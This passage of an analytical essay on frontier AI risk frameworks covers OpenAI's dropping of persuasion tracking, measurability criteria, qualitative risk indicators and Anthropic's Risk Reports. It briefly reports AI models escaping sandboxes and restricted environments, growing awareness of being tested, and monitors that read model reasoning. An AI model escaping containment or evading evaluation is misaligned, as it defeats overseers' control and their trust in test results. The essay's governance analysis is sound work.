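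In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either an AI or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. On average, participants who talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more than the control group, and those who talked to the AI gave about 21p more.

These effects faded. In September 2026 the researchers recontacted people from the first three experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new gift about four and a half months later.

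### From changed minds to severe harm

In the British results, the AI moved opinion more than twice as far as random members of the public did, which puts it well past the 2023 description of Medium on OpenAI's abandoned scale. It is nowhere near Critical, which would require persuading "almost anyone" to act against their own interests. Among people who opposed a proposal at the start, 48% supported it after talking to the AI. That is a much higher share than the human persuaders achieved, but it is still less than half, and these people only agreed with a policy in a survey.

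It is unclear whether the AI has reached High. It can beat a world champion in a private text conversation, but a person who changes a whole country usually also has fame, allies, money and an audience, which a test of conversation can't measure.

Audience size is particularly important. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the number of people who see a message tends to vary far more than how persuasive each message is, and that few people outside a paid study will spend 14 minutes arguing with a chatbot about policy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 50 such conversations changes a vote in a country of ten million voters. A campaign would gain 1,000 votes if 0.5% of voters had such a conversation and 40,000 if 20% did, with the same model and the same test score. If the campaign's opponents use the model too, the gains may largely cancel out.

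Even a large effect on opinion isn't necessarily harmful. Helping a novice make a pathogen is dangerous in almost any circumstances, but a persuasive model could talk people into taking a vaccine as easily as out of it. Goldman and Kahn mention research in which chatbots got people to question conspiracy theories. To judge the harm, an evaluator would need to know what the model was arguing for, whether its claims were true, and what people would have read or heard otherwise.

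OpenAI could have made a respectable case that persuasion fails its measurability criterion. The criterion requires a test that closely tracks the potential for *severe harm*, and a score from a chat experiment does not. Researchers can measure persuasion itself quite well, though, arguably better than they can measure help with laboratory work, because they can observe real people changing their minds.

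To fix this, researchers would need to study actual campaigns, find out how often people discuss politics with AI, and follow people for longer, rather than run more experiments of the same kind. Outsiders can't do all of this alone, however much funding they have, because developers hold much of the relevant usage data.

### OpenAI's position in 2026

OpenAI returned to the subject in May 2026 in its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to meet legal requirements. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks and defines it to include influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion or undermine democracy.

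OpenAI has set tiers for the other three risks and estimates how likely and how severe the harm from them would be. It has set no tiers for manipulation and says it is "still in the early stages" of developing an approach, which it calls "exploratory". Google also uses the word "exploratory", but to describe a threshold it has set.

OpenAI's explanation has also changed. In 2025 it said that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm. In 2026 it accepted manipulation as a systemic risk, under a legal definition with a lower threshold, but said that the field is new and that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. This is much closer to an argument from measurability, and makes the case look more like the measurability circle than it did at first. Thirteen months after OpenAI gave up its commitment to test for persuasion before release, it had no settled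 way to assess the risk.

Dropping persuasion may have slowed that work. But OpenAI may have thought that tests before release were the wrong tool, and would then have invested little in them even if persuasion had stayed on its list. Its preference for monitoring has some merit, since reach and purpose become visible only once people use a model. But monitoring finds an influence operation after it has started, and OpenAI can't see everything that happens to a message once it leaves its services. A developer can also test before release and monitor afterwards, as Google plans to.

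A government institute and a rival developer both supported large studies, so the premise that nobody else will pay for the tests is weak in this case. The British study included OpenAI's models. This work gives OpenAI methods it could adopt but does not oblige the company to act on the results. Under the 2023 framework, evidence that AI could out-argue world champions would have forced OpenAI to decide whether its models had reached High. Under the governance framework, OpenAI checks before release whether a model has reached a new tier, but the framework has no tier for manipulation.

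## The case for requiring measurement first

A developer can have reasonable grounds for declining to track a risk it cannot measure. OpenAI lists measurability among its criteria without explaining why, so anyone defending the requirement has to supply the reasons. At least four deserve an answer.

### Thresholds need a trigger

If nobody can tell whether a model has reached a capability threshold, the developer's commitment to act at that threshold is empty, and a company that wants to release the model will usually find a reason to think the model hasn't reached it. OpenAI's old High level for persuasion, the "country-wide change agent", had this defect.

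A number also gives outsiders something to check. Supporters say shared, measurable thresholds would be easier to compare and enforce than vague promises, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). The article is about a proposal that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published on 22 November 2026. He wants developers to agree on limits based partly on a measure called perplexity, and not to cross them until people can better understand and monitor what AI systems do.

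Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each step, testers record the probability the model gave to the token (a word or part of a word) that came next. They average the negative logarithms of these probabilities to get the log-perplexity, and a lower figure means better predictions. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main dataset and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). If these are natural logarithms, GPT-4's perplexity was about 2.5, so its uncertainty about the next token was roughly that of a choice among 2.5 equally likely options.

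Perplexity would fail OpenAI's own measurability criterion because it does not closely track the potential for any particular harm. Pachocki says that transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerged below 0.8, but that this was not obvious in advance. He expects more such abilities to emerge between 0.68 and 0.7. In Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he admits that OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

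His proposal suggests a good reply to the argument about triggers. A threshold needs a measure, but that measure doesn't have to be of the risk in question. A limit on perplexity could hold back a model whose most dangerous ability nobody had thought to test. The trigger could also be an event, so that the rule applies whatever the model has scored. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward.

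Perplexity is still an awkward trigger. Pachocki notes that developers use different datasets, and that letting a model reason step by step makes it more capable without lowering its perplexity. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. IBTimes Australia adds that the proposal does not specify what developers must achieve before crossing the limit, or who would confirm that they had. Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that the conditions for passing the first limit should focus on how well people can monitor a model. They conceded that interpreting shared standards would take some judgement.

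Outsiders also struggle to check the thresholds for risks that OpenAI already tracks. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that version 2 does not discuss the details of the capability evaluations. A measure makes outside checking possible only if the developer publishes enough detail.

### A poor test can mislead

People tend to treat a passed test as good news, even if the test is poor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer thinks there is an 8% chance that its new model is dangerous. Its test flags 60% of dangerous models and 30% of safe ones. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls only to 4.7%. Anyone who treats the pass as proof of safety will be wrong about one time in 21, which is a high error rate if the harm is an epidemic.

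A test can also measure the wrong thing. Casper and colleagues cite a study which found that many benchmarks meant to measure a model's harmlessness mostly reflected its general ability. A developer using such a benchmark could see its safety score rise with each release only because its models were becoming more capable. On this view, it is more honest for the developer to say that it cannot test for the risk yet than to publish the score.

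But people also feel reassured when there is no bad news. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986, and Casper and colleagues cite that record as one reason engineers neglected safety warnings before the tenth. A developer that never looks for a danger builds up the same kind of record. Its reports will show good results for the risks it tracks, and many readers won't notice which risks are missing.

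The developer could instead announce in advance that an alarm from a poor test will lead to further work, but that a pass will not count in favour of release. In the example, an alarm raises the chance of danger from 8% to 14.8%, which may be enough to justify a closer look. Following this rule takes discipline, because a manager with a deadline will want to mention a pass. But the problem is how people use the result, and a rule about its use would address that more directly than a rule against testing.

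### Staff should work where they can change a decision

Few people can design a good test for a dangerous ability, and working on one risk leaves them less time for others. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* presents its five criteria as a way to identify capabilities that the company should prepare for in advance. OpenAI applied similar reasoning to its thresholds when it deleted the Low and Medium levels, explaining that they had played no operational role.

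The same invented test shows why this argument has force. Suppose a precaution costs $10 million and fully prevents a harm of $100 million. It is worth buying only if the chance of danger is above 10%. If the developer initially puts that chance at 5%, an alarm from the poor test raises it only to 9.5%. The developer still shouldn't buy the precaution, so it would have paid for a test that could not change its decision.

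If the developer's initial estimate is 8%, the same test becomes useful. The developer would otherwise buy no precaution and expect to lose $8 million. Buying the precaution if the test raises an alarm reduces the expected loss to $6.44 million, including the cost of the precaution.

| Chance of danger before testing | Test | Chance of danger after an alarm | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Poor | 9.5% | None |
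| 8% | Poor | 14.8% | $1.56 million |
| 1% | Perfect | 100% | $0.9 million |

The last row is a problem for a measurability requirement because a perfect test for a risk with a 1% chance of danger prevents less harm than a poor test for a risk with an 8% chance. A developer that wanted its staff to have the most effect would consider how likely and how severe each danger was, as well as how good the test was, and would sometimes choose the poor test.

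These figures also leave out what the staff learn. Work on a mature test may only confirm what everyone expected, while a first attempt at a new one can show whether a better version is feasible. But a virologist moved from biology to autonomous replication might contribute very little, so a developer may be right to leave its specialists where they are until it can hire others.

### Speculative risks could crowd the list

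People can imagine many ways for AI to cause a disaster. A safety team that tracked every one would spend its time writing threat models for all of them and might neglect the few that mattered. OpenAI says in its framework that only a limited number of AI capabilities could pose new risks of severe harm. It sets a high threshold for severity so that the worst risks receive attention in proportion to their size.

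Some researchers doubt that anyone can even rank the speculative risks. Casper and colleagues quote Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who wrote *AI Snake Oil*, arguing that nobody has past data to calibrate estimates of the risk from human-level AI. Requiring measurement would at least stop people from prioritizing a vivid story over a duller danger with better evidence.

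OpenAI's other four criteria already screen out much of the speculation, though. The measurability criterion only makes a difference for risks that have met the other four, and those risks are no longer idle speculation. A defender of the measurability criterion could answer that plausibility is a low bar, since it only requires a causal path and imaginative people can always identify one. The natural remedy is to require a better account of that path.

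Opinions about which risks are speculative can also change quickly. In 2024 the congresswoman Zoe Lofgren and several colleagues objected to a California AI safety bill for its "misplaced emphasis on hypothetical risks". In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and its attorney general said the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These are allegations, and a break-in is far less serious than the mass casualties that the bill's opponents doubted. But a developer that waited to work on loss of control until it no longer seemed hypothetical would have started late.

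### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

SB 1047, the bill Lofgren opposed, set off a wider argument about how much evidence governments need before they regulate AI. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the bill and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science".

Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence for the risks it addresses should meet a high standard. They worried that major legislation passed without a clear understanding of those risks might do more harm than good. The publication Transformer read many such appeals to evidence as implying that policy should not address catastrophic risks until people learn more.

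Bommasani and colleagues asked for more investment in studying a broad range of risks, from discrimination and scams to biosecurity and extreme risks. They wanted an early-warning system, combining laboratory tests with monitoring of real use, as soon as possible. They also proposed a blueprint that would match possible events, such as a model gaining a specific ability, to candidate policies, much as a capability threshold does. People who disagree about how likely an event is could then still agree on what to do if it happens.

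By July 2025 the same seventeen researchers, joined by three others, were placing more emphasis on gathering evidence. They acknowledged that tobacco companies had exploited inconclusive studies to delay action, and that fossil fuel companies had misled the public about climate change. They recommended that governments encourage testing before release, require major developers to disclose more about their safety practices, and protect outside researchers who test models in good faith. They listed AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control among the risks with only partial evidence, and treated experts' disagreement about these risks as a reason to gather more.

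Casper and colleagues argue that demanding evidence first can prevent people from collecting it. Part of the problem is that some impacts are much easier to measure than others. Developers can easily spot when a model insults a demographic group and train it to stop. The same model may still subtly associate different groups with different ideas, which is harder for researchers to detect. A government that acts only on existing evidence will tend to deal with the insults and neglect the associations.

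They then distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. For example, banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not always a decisive one. But they argue that the less a government knows, the more it gains from process rules that make developers register their models, assess risks and report incidents.

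One objection they consider is that such duties would burden developers. They reply that paperwork is far less of a burden than a ban, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already committed to the most demanding measures, such as risk assessments. This reply is weaker for a small company that has made no such commitments, but the authors also defend thresholds based on cost and computing power, which would exempt most small companies.

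The other objection is that documents produced under process rules could lead to stricter rules or lawsuits later. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded people, and that a democracy should not protect itself from information. Their answer is correct but incomplete, because people can also misread ambiguous evidence, especially when a frightening test result reaches the public with little context.

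Their history of tobacco and climate policy shows that industries have used demands for proof to delay action. It doesn't measure how much evidence went uncollected as a result, so the claim that the demand itself suppresses evidence rests mostly on reasoning about incentives. They also criticise five of the seventeen authors on the other side for leaving industry affiliations out of the 2024 article. That complaint is fair but has no bearing on whether the article's argument is correct.

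The two groups' positions are fairly close in substance. Both would want stronger evidence for a rule that restricts developers than for one that requires them to investigate.

### From government rules to a company's own list

Both groups are arguing about government policy, and most of the differences between a law and a company's list of tracked risks weaken the case for waiting. A bad law binds every developer and may take years to repeal, whereas OpenAI can revise its framework whenever it likes. When a mistake is easier to correct, a developer needs less evidence before trying something.

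A developer also controls much of the evidence. OpenAI has the models, the usage data and the staff to study them, while governments often depend on companies for information about AI models. When a developer says that evidence is lacking, the gap is partly a result of its own earlier decisions about what to study, whereas a government may not be able to fill it easily.

A company may also have a motive for those decisions. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies about engineers who report design flaws by email, because an opposing lawyer could later use the emails in court. Studying a risk creates similar records, and a measurability requirement would give a company a respectable reason to avoid creating them. No public evidence shows that OpenAI adopted its criterion for this reason, but any company that expects lawsuits has this incentive.

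A company has good reason to want solid evidence before it promises to hold back a model, because keeping that promise is expensive even when no law requires it. Altman and Brockman say that OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 "at a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards.

The distinction between substantive and process regulation therefore also applies within a framework. The threat models, tests and published results that come with tracking resemble process regulation, while the promises to delay a release or halt development resemble substantive regulation. The measurability criterion requires the same evidence for all of these, although both groups in the policy dispute would probably require it only for the promises to delay or halt.

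### Whether tracked risks deserve the confidence

The defence assumes that tests for tracked risks are good enough to rely on. Barnett and Thiergart gave reasons to doubt this in 2024. One of their examples is CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a common type of software flaw. When a project called Naptime gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% of the flaws on its first attempt and all of them when allowed several. A developer with a warning level of 50% would have classed the model as safe after the first test and dangerous after the second, although only the supporting software had changed.

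They also questioned whether warnings arrive in time. Developers hope a milder "precursor" ability will appear before the dangerous one. But a model might pass from one to the other between two rounds of testing, or both might appear together because the same improvement in training produced them.

Some of these problems have eased since. Tests cannot prove that a model lacks an ability, but this matters little once the model has shown it. When OpenAI's testers watched Astra break out of a hardened browser, they did not need to know the upper limit of its skill to act. Outsiders can also look more closely than they could in 2024. ITPro reports that Transluce, one of OpenAI's four outside assessors, will examine what the company's own alignment evaluations miss.

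Free Press Journal reports that Pachocki expects current methods of auditing a model's alignment to degrade further and models to become more aware of when they are being tested. His perplexity figures also leave the forecasting problem mostly unsolved, because OpenAI now has a rough idea of when new abilities will appear but can't say what they will be. A developer needs to know what an ability is before it can write a test for it.

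Tests for tracked risks therefore deserve confidence when they find a danger, and considerably less when they find none. As Barnett and Thiergart wrote, evaluations can show the latest point at which someone must act. The worry about false assurance applies to biology and AI self-improvement as much as to the risks OpenAI leaves out, so a defender of the measurement requirement can't consistently raise it against the excluded risks alone.

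### A bar on thresholds or a bar on tracking

OpenAI's definition of tracking includes thresholds, but a developer could do part of the work without them. It could put someone in charge of a risk, keep the threat model up to date, look for signs of the risk in every covered model and publish what it finds. A measurability requirement might forbid only the thresholds, or this lighter work too.

The argument about triggers supports banning thresholds that nobody can apply. It doesn't justify ending the search for a risk, because staff can study a model before deciding what finding would halt its release. The argument about false assurance supports a different restriction: a developer should not use a weak test to clear a model. It might also justify delaying publication of a misleading score, but it doesn't justify stopping work on the test, because the developer needs that work to get a better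 one.

Only the other two arguments could justify doing nothing. Even a light review takes staff time, so a developer can reasonably ignore a risk if a review is very unlikely to change any decision. But that depends on how likely and severe the harm is, as well as how good the test is, and a severe risk with a poor test may well deserve the time. The worry about speculation could also justify leaving a risk off every list, but only if the account of how the harm would happen is weak, in which case the risk should be excluded as implausible.

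OpenAI's Research Categories already partly follow this division, since they involve research but have no thresholds. OpenAI also doesn't promise to check each new model for these risks, and only the staff and computing power required could justify that omission. For autonomy, at least, those requirements cannot be prohibitive, since OpenAI was testing for it continuously by November 2026.

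## Tracking a risk by qualitative indicators

A developer can track a risk that has no validated evaluation by using qualitative indicators, which are signs of rising risk that people judge against a written description. Avalanche forecasters, for example, examine the snow, recent slides and the weather, then choose one of five danger levels, each defined in a few sentences. Local authorities close roads based on the chosen level, even though no instrument measures it.

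### Where the evidence comes from

A developer has at least six ways to gather and organise such evidence.

| Method | What people observe | Who judges it | What it can trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured expert judgement | Specialists' estimates of how likely each step towards a harm is | A panel, with an organiser who combines the answers | Stronger safeguards once the estimate passes an agreed level |
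| Written scenarios | Which steps of a described path to harm have become possible | The manager responsible for the risk, checked by outside reviewers | Work on a safeguard against the next step |
| Expert red-teaming | What specialists can get the model to do when they try to cause harm with it | The specialists, then a reviewer who decides how serious it is | A repair, a closer study or a new risk on the list |
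| Incident and misuse reports | Harm, or an attempt at it, that has already happened | Investigators inside or outside the company | Account bans, new safeguards or a higher risk rating |
| Monitoring of deployed models | Patterns in how people use the model and what it does | Automated monitors, then staff | Interrupting a task or limiting access |
| Key risk indicators | Any signal that the developer has tied to a risk in advance | The manager responsible, checked by auditors | The safeguard paired with that signal |

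*Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes the Delphi method, a form of structured expert judgement in which experts answer in several rounds, see one another's anonymised answers, and interact only under set rules. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) applies a variant called IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). Experts look at a benchmark task and estimate how much a model that can do it would change each part of an attack, such as the chance that a criminal gets past a company's defences. They repeat this for five levels of ability. To reduce overconfidence, experts give four answers to each question: the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and how sure they are that the true value lies within the range.

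Few published frameworks include written scenarios. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scored the policies of twelve developers, found that only Meta and xAI publish concrete threat scenarios or causal pathways. xAI, for example, breaks the process of making a biological or chemical weapon with AI into five steps.

Red-teaming is most useful here when it is open-ended, meaning that the specialists aren't limited to a list of known dangers. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of models that can read very long documents. A model that learned little dangerous biology in training might still help an attacker who gives it the right papers, and a test of what the model already knows would miss this.

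Incident reports and monitoring cover what happens once people, including the developer's own staff, use a model. OpenAI's monitors for Astra check the model's written reasoning and trigger a security response that can interrupt risky activity. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI described an internal model that broke out of restricted environments to reach narrow goals, which it had not done in tests before deployment.

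### Key risk indicators

Campos and colleagues took the idea of a key risk indicator from older industries. It is a measurable proxy for a risk, with a threshold. A key control indicator is a similar proxy for a safeguard. Each risk indicator is paired with a control indicator, which must reach its own threshold when the risk indicator passes its threshold. In their fictional example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, must be kept at a specified level of security so that the chance of it causing $500 million in damage stays below 1% a year.

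The example has three quantities: the model's ability, the strength of the safeguard and the risk people will accept. Fixing any two determines the third. If a developer can't make the safeguard strong enough, Campos and colleagues want it to stop development until it can.

Two proposals would change how developers handle excluded risks. The first is for developers to watch signals outside the model, such as growing use of AI by cybercriminals, and to count real incidents in usage logs after release. The second would let a developer leave out a known risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and the reasons are put in writing. Under OpenAI's measurability criterion, by contrast, a risk is left out until someone shows how to test for it.

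Campos and colleagues still define their indicators as *measurable* signals, but they don't limit these to capability evaluations. An incident count would also qualify. Where the size of a harm is hard to express as a number, they accept a described scenario with a limit on its probability, such as a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

For now, that probability would mostly come from expert panels. Campos and colleagues concede that linking abilities to risks in numbers "remains challenging". The figure of 10% is only as reliable as the panel that produced it, even though it looks more precise than a word like "unlikely".

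### What the frameworks contain now

Developers already rely heavily on qualitative descriptions of risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta the highest score for qualitative risk thresholds, 50%, because they describe several levels of danger that lead to different responses. Eight of the twelve developers scored 10% or less on numerical thresholds. Many developers use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful".

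The frameworks hardly include the other methods. Ten developers scored 10% or less on watching for changes outside their models, such as what attackers can do, and nine scored 10% or less on monitoring released models for new risks. So a typical framework describes its danger levels in words but commits the developer to gathering little evidence about them beyond capability tests.

The assessors who gave these marks, from the research group SaferAI, measured the frameworks against an ideal set out by Campos and colleagues, who are also mostly from SaferAI. They read only the frameworks, and a company may do more or less than its framework promises. For Anthropic, they scored version 2.2 of its policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

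### Acting when a threshold can't be ruled out

Developers have several times applied safeguards without proof that a model was dangerous. In June 2025, OpenAI set out stronger protections because its models were approaching its High threshold in biology. In July, it released ChatGPT agent with the safeguards for that level, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Later, before it had treated any model as High in cybersecurity, OpenAI was planning "as though each new model could reach" that level.

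OpenAI's decision on Astra in August 2026 followed the same pattern. The company had only a few days of internal results when it concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level. It paused some of the work, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and said it would work with government agencies to test the model.

Anthropic faced a similar problem with a threshold for AI research, the ability to fully automate entry-level work in that field. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, much as it would have had to if the model had crossed the threshold.

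All of these risks were tracked and had tests. OpenAI suspected Astra largely because the model had done so well in evaluations, and a developer that never looks for an ability won't get that warning. The rule "act if you can't rule it out" also can't simply be applied to excluded risks. A company can't rule out a danger it has never examined, so the rule would require precautions against every danger anyone could imagine.

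A workable version must either require some positive sign first, such as an incident or a red-team success, or have a default action cheap enough to apply to every risk that has passed a basic check of plausibility and severity. The precedents show only that a company can take expensive action on an inconclusive judgement.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic has gone furthest in replacing preset tests with written reasoning. Since version 3 (February 2026), its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been built around Risk Reports, which the company publishes every three to six months. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It recommends that all developers make a "strong argument" that a given catastrophe won't become significantly more likely, but it doesn't promise to meet this standard itself if its competitors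 don't.

In a Risk Report, Anthropic must explain how it chose the threats it assesses, what it knows about each model's abilities and behaviour, which safeguards are in place, and how well they work. It then estimates the remaining risk and explains why the benefits justify it. Staff experts write the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the report is adequate and what to do about development and release.

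The reports cover at least four threats: known chemical and biological weapons, new chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Manipulation isn't among them. A developer that stops requiring a validated test can therefore still leave out a risk.

Ease of testing also affects how the threats on the list are evaluated. Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers fields such as energy, robotics and weapons development, but for now Anthropic evaluates only AI research, partly because that is "more tractable to assess". Another of its reasons is that faster AI research could quickly bring on all the other threats.

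Anthropic's first Risk Report argued that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models automating research was very low. METR, an outside organization, reviewed that section with access to some unpublished material. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." The review shows that an outsider can check a written argument and find it inadequate, but it doesn't show that the risk was high. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

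According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" in its second report. It also revised its view of known chemical and biological weapons after finding a gap in its classifiers that it had missed for eleven months. No capability evaluation would have revealed that gap, because the fault was in a safeguard. The rating for automated research stayed at "low", but with less confidence, because models had become too capable for the best tests.

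Anthropic must arrange an outside review only if a report both covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and has redactions that keep readers from judging the conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, can also ask for one. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi points out that the Trust had not done so for the August report, and he thinks it should next time.

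### An illustration for harmful manipulation

**The scheme below is invented** to illustrate how this might look for a risk that OpenAI removed from tracking and still has no tiers for. No developer uses it, and no one has tried its levels on real cases.

A panel of five people from outside the company meets on 1 March and 1 September, and within two weeks of any serious incident. Each member rates four indicators independently before the group discusses them. The members then rate each indicator again, and the panel uses the median.

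| Indicator | Low | Elevated | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mock campaign** run by experienced campaigners with the model's help | The model drafts messages and people do the planning | The model plans and runs most of the campaign, with people correcting it | The model runs the whole campaign alone and beats an experienced team |
| **Known misuse** | Investigators find isolated accounts with no real audience | A coordinated operation reaches people outside its own accounts | Investigators link an operation to serious harm, such as people refusing a vaccine in an epidemic |
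| **Reach** | Few people discuss politics or health with the model | Such conversations are common in at least one large group | The model is a main source of political or health advice for much of a country |
| **Detection** | Investigators usually expose operations within days | They usually need weeks | They need months, or find operations by accident |

The ratings lead to fixed actions:

| Ratings | What the company must do |
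|---|---|
| All Low | Wait for the next review |
| One Elevated, none High | Pay for a study of that indicator and finish it before the next review |
| Two or more Elevated and none High, or exactly one High | Do the same for each indicator above Low, and block political and health persuasion for unverified accounts before the next release |
| Two or more High | Release no more capable model until fewer than two are High |

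If the panel has no evidence on an indicator at two reviews in a row, that indicator counts as Elevated.

Suppose that in September the panel rates the mock campaign Elevated and misuse and reach Low, and the company again supplies nothing on detection. Detection then counts as Elevated by default. Because two indicators are now Elevated, the company has to block some uses before its next release. It could have avoided this by paying for a study that supported a Low rating for detection.

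The table doesn't make clear whether an operation that reaches forty strangers is Elevated, so the panel would need worked examples alongside the descriptions. The detection indicator is also biased in the company's favor, because it covers only operations that somebody eventually exposed. The company could plant harmless test operations and measure how long its investigators take to find them.

### How reliable the judges are

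People who rate the same evidence may disagree, and a clear description only partly prevents this. When Prandi and colleagues used a language model to sort benchmark questions by the ability they test, its classifications agreed fairly well with those of human experts. But deciding whether a question is about hacking is easier than deciding whether the chance of a catastrophe is "low".

Some disagreements between raters arise because they are rating different things. SaferAI gave Meta's framework 21% and Google DeepMind's 20%, while AI Lab Watch, another rating project, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. SaferAI's assessors explain that they scored explicit commitments in one document, whereas other raters also considered things like published safety research.

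Judges can also agree and be wrong. The experts and forecasters who predicted the outcome of the randomised biology trial greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed, with or without AI, though they may still have been right that AI helps.

Risk analysts have known about experts' overconfidence for decades. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a check in which experts also answer questions whose answers the organiser knows or will soon learn. An expert's 90% ranges should miss the correct answer about one time in ten, but many experts' ranges miss much more often. The organiser then gives more weight to the experts who did well on these questions.

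This check is harder to apply to AI. An avalanche forecaster learns within days whether the slope held, but nobody can score a panel's forecasts of catastrophes that have never happened. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), workshop participants worried that experts are scarce and expensive, and that few know both AI and the area of the risk. The work is also laborious, since a risk model with 20 quantities and five levels of ability needs 100 estimates from each expert, or 200 over two rounds.

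Using language models to simulate experts would be cheaper than consulting human ones. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) compared simulated and human experts on a model of ransomware attacks. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never differed by more than 15%. However, the simulated experts sometimes estimated that a model able to do a harder task would help an attacker less than one able to do an easier task, which makes no sense. The human experts did not make this mistake, though their estimates varied more. The closeness of the two sets of estimates is also only reassuring if the human ones were right.

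Variety among the judges makes a panel more reliable. Suppose each of five judges has a 70% chance of correctly saying whether a risk is above some level. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If they all rely on the same misleading report from the company, the panel is no more accurate than a single judge.

To help assess the panel members' judgement, the organiser can ask them to forecast events whose outcomes will soon be known, such as whether investigators will expose an influence operation of a certain size by the next review. The organiser can then give each forecast a Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Someone who said 20% for an event that happened scores 0.64, worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. After a few years, the organiser would know whom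 to trust on such questions, though skill at forecasting ordinary misuse may not carry over to catastrophes.

### Wording, pressure and delay

Vague wording lets a company decide afterwards what it meant, but public criticism can fix some of the vagueness. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic wrote of AI compressing two years of progress into one. Readers noticed that this could mean either faster progress in AI's abilities or more productive researchers. Anthropic clarified within six weeks that it meant faster progress in AI's abilities. It now adds the example that if AI systems normally improve ninefold a year in effective scale, doubled progress would mean improving about 81-fold in a year.

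Commercial pressure is harder to fix. A manager who has promised a launch in May will be tempted to read "most of the campaign" as "some of the campaign". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objects that Anthropic's new policy makes flexibility its basic design principle, and that the change from the previous version broke promises many people had relied on. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, is more sympathetic. It argues that honesty about constraints is better than retaining commitments that a company won't follow, and that the result depends on how Anthropic carries out the changes and how other companies react.

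Numerical thresholds are subject to this pressure too, because a company that can rewrite its own rules can remove a score as easily as a description. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking, and the final framework, published in August, no longer included them.

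Independent judges are a better protection than numbers, and companies have shown that they can let them in. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the risks from misaligned AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR disclosed where it had left out information that mattered to its conclusions. But the companies chose to take part, and a panel can't force anyone to act on its findings. Companies mostly lack the usual internal checks. SaferAI gave seven of the twelve developers it scored 0% for involving internal auditors.

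Some indicators also come too late. By the time investigators link an operation to vaccine refusals, people may have died, and a panel that meets twice a year can add months of delay. In the illustration, the mock campaign and the figures on reach can give earlier warning than reports of misuse. A developer could let early signs trigger cheap measures and reserve expensive ones for stronger evidence. This won't help with a sudden, unprecedented harm, which requires either a real test or a precaution that is always in force.

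### Better tests or a substitute for them

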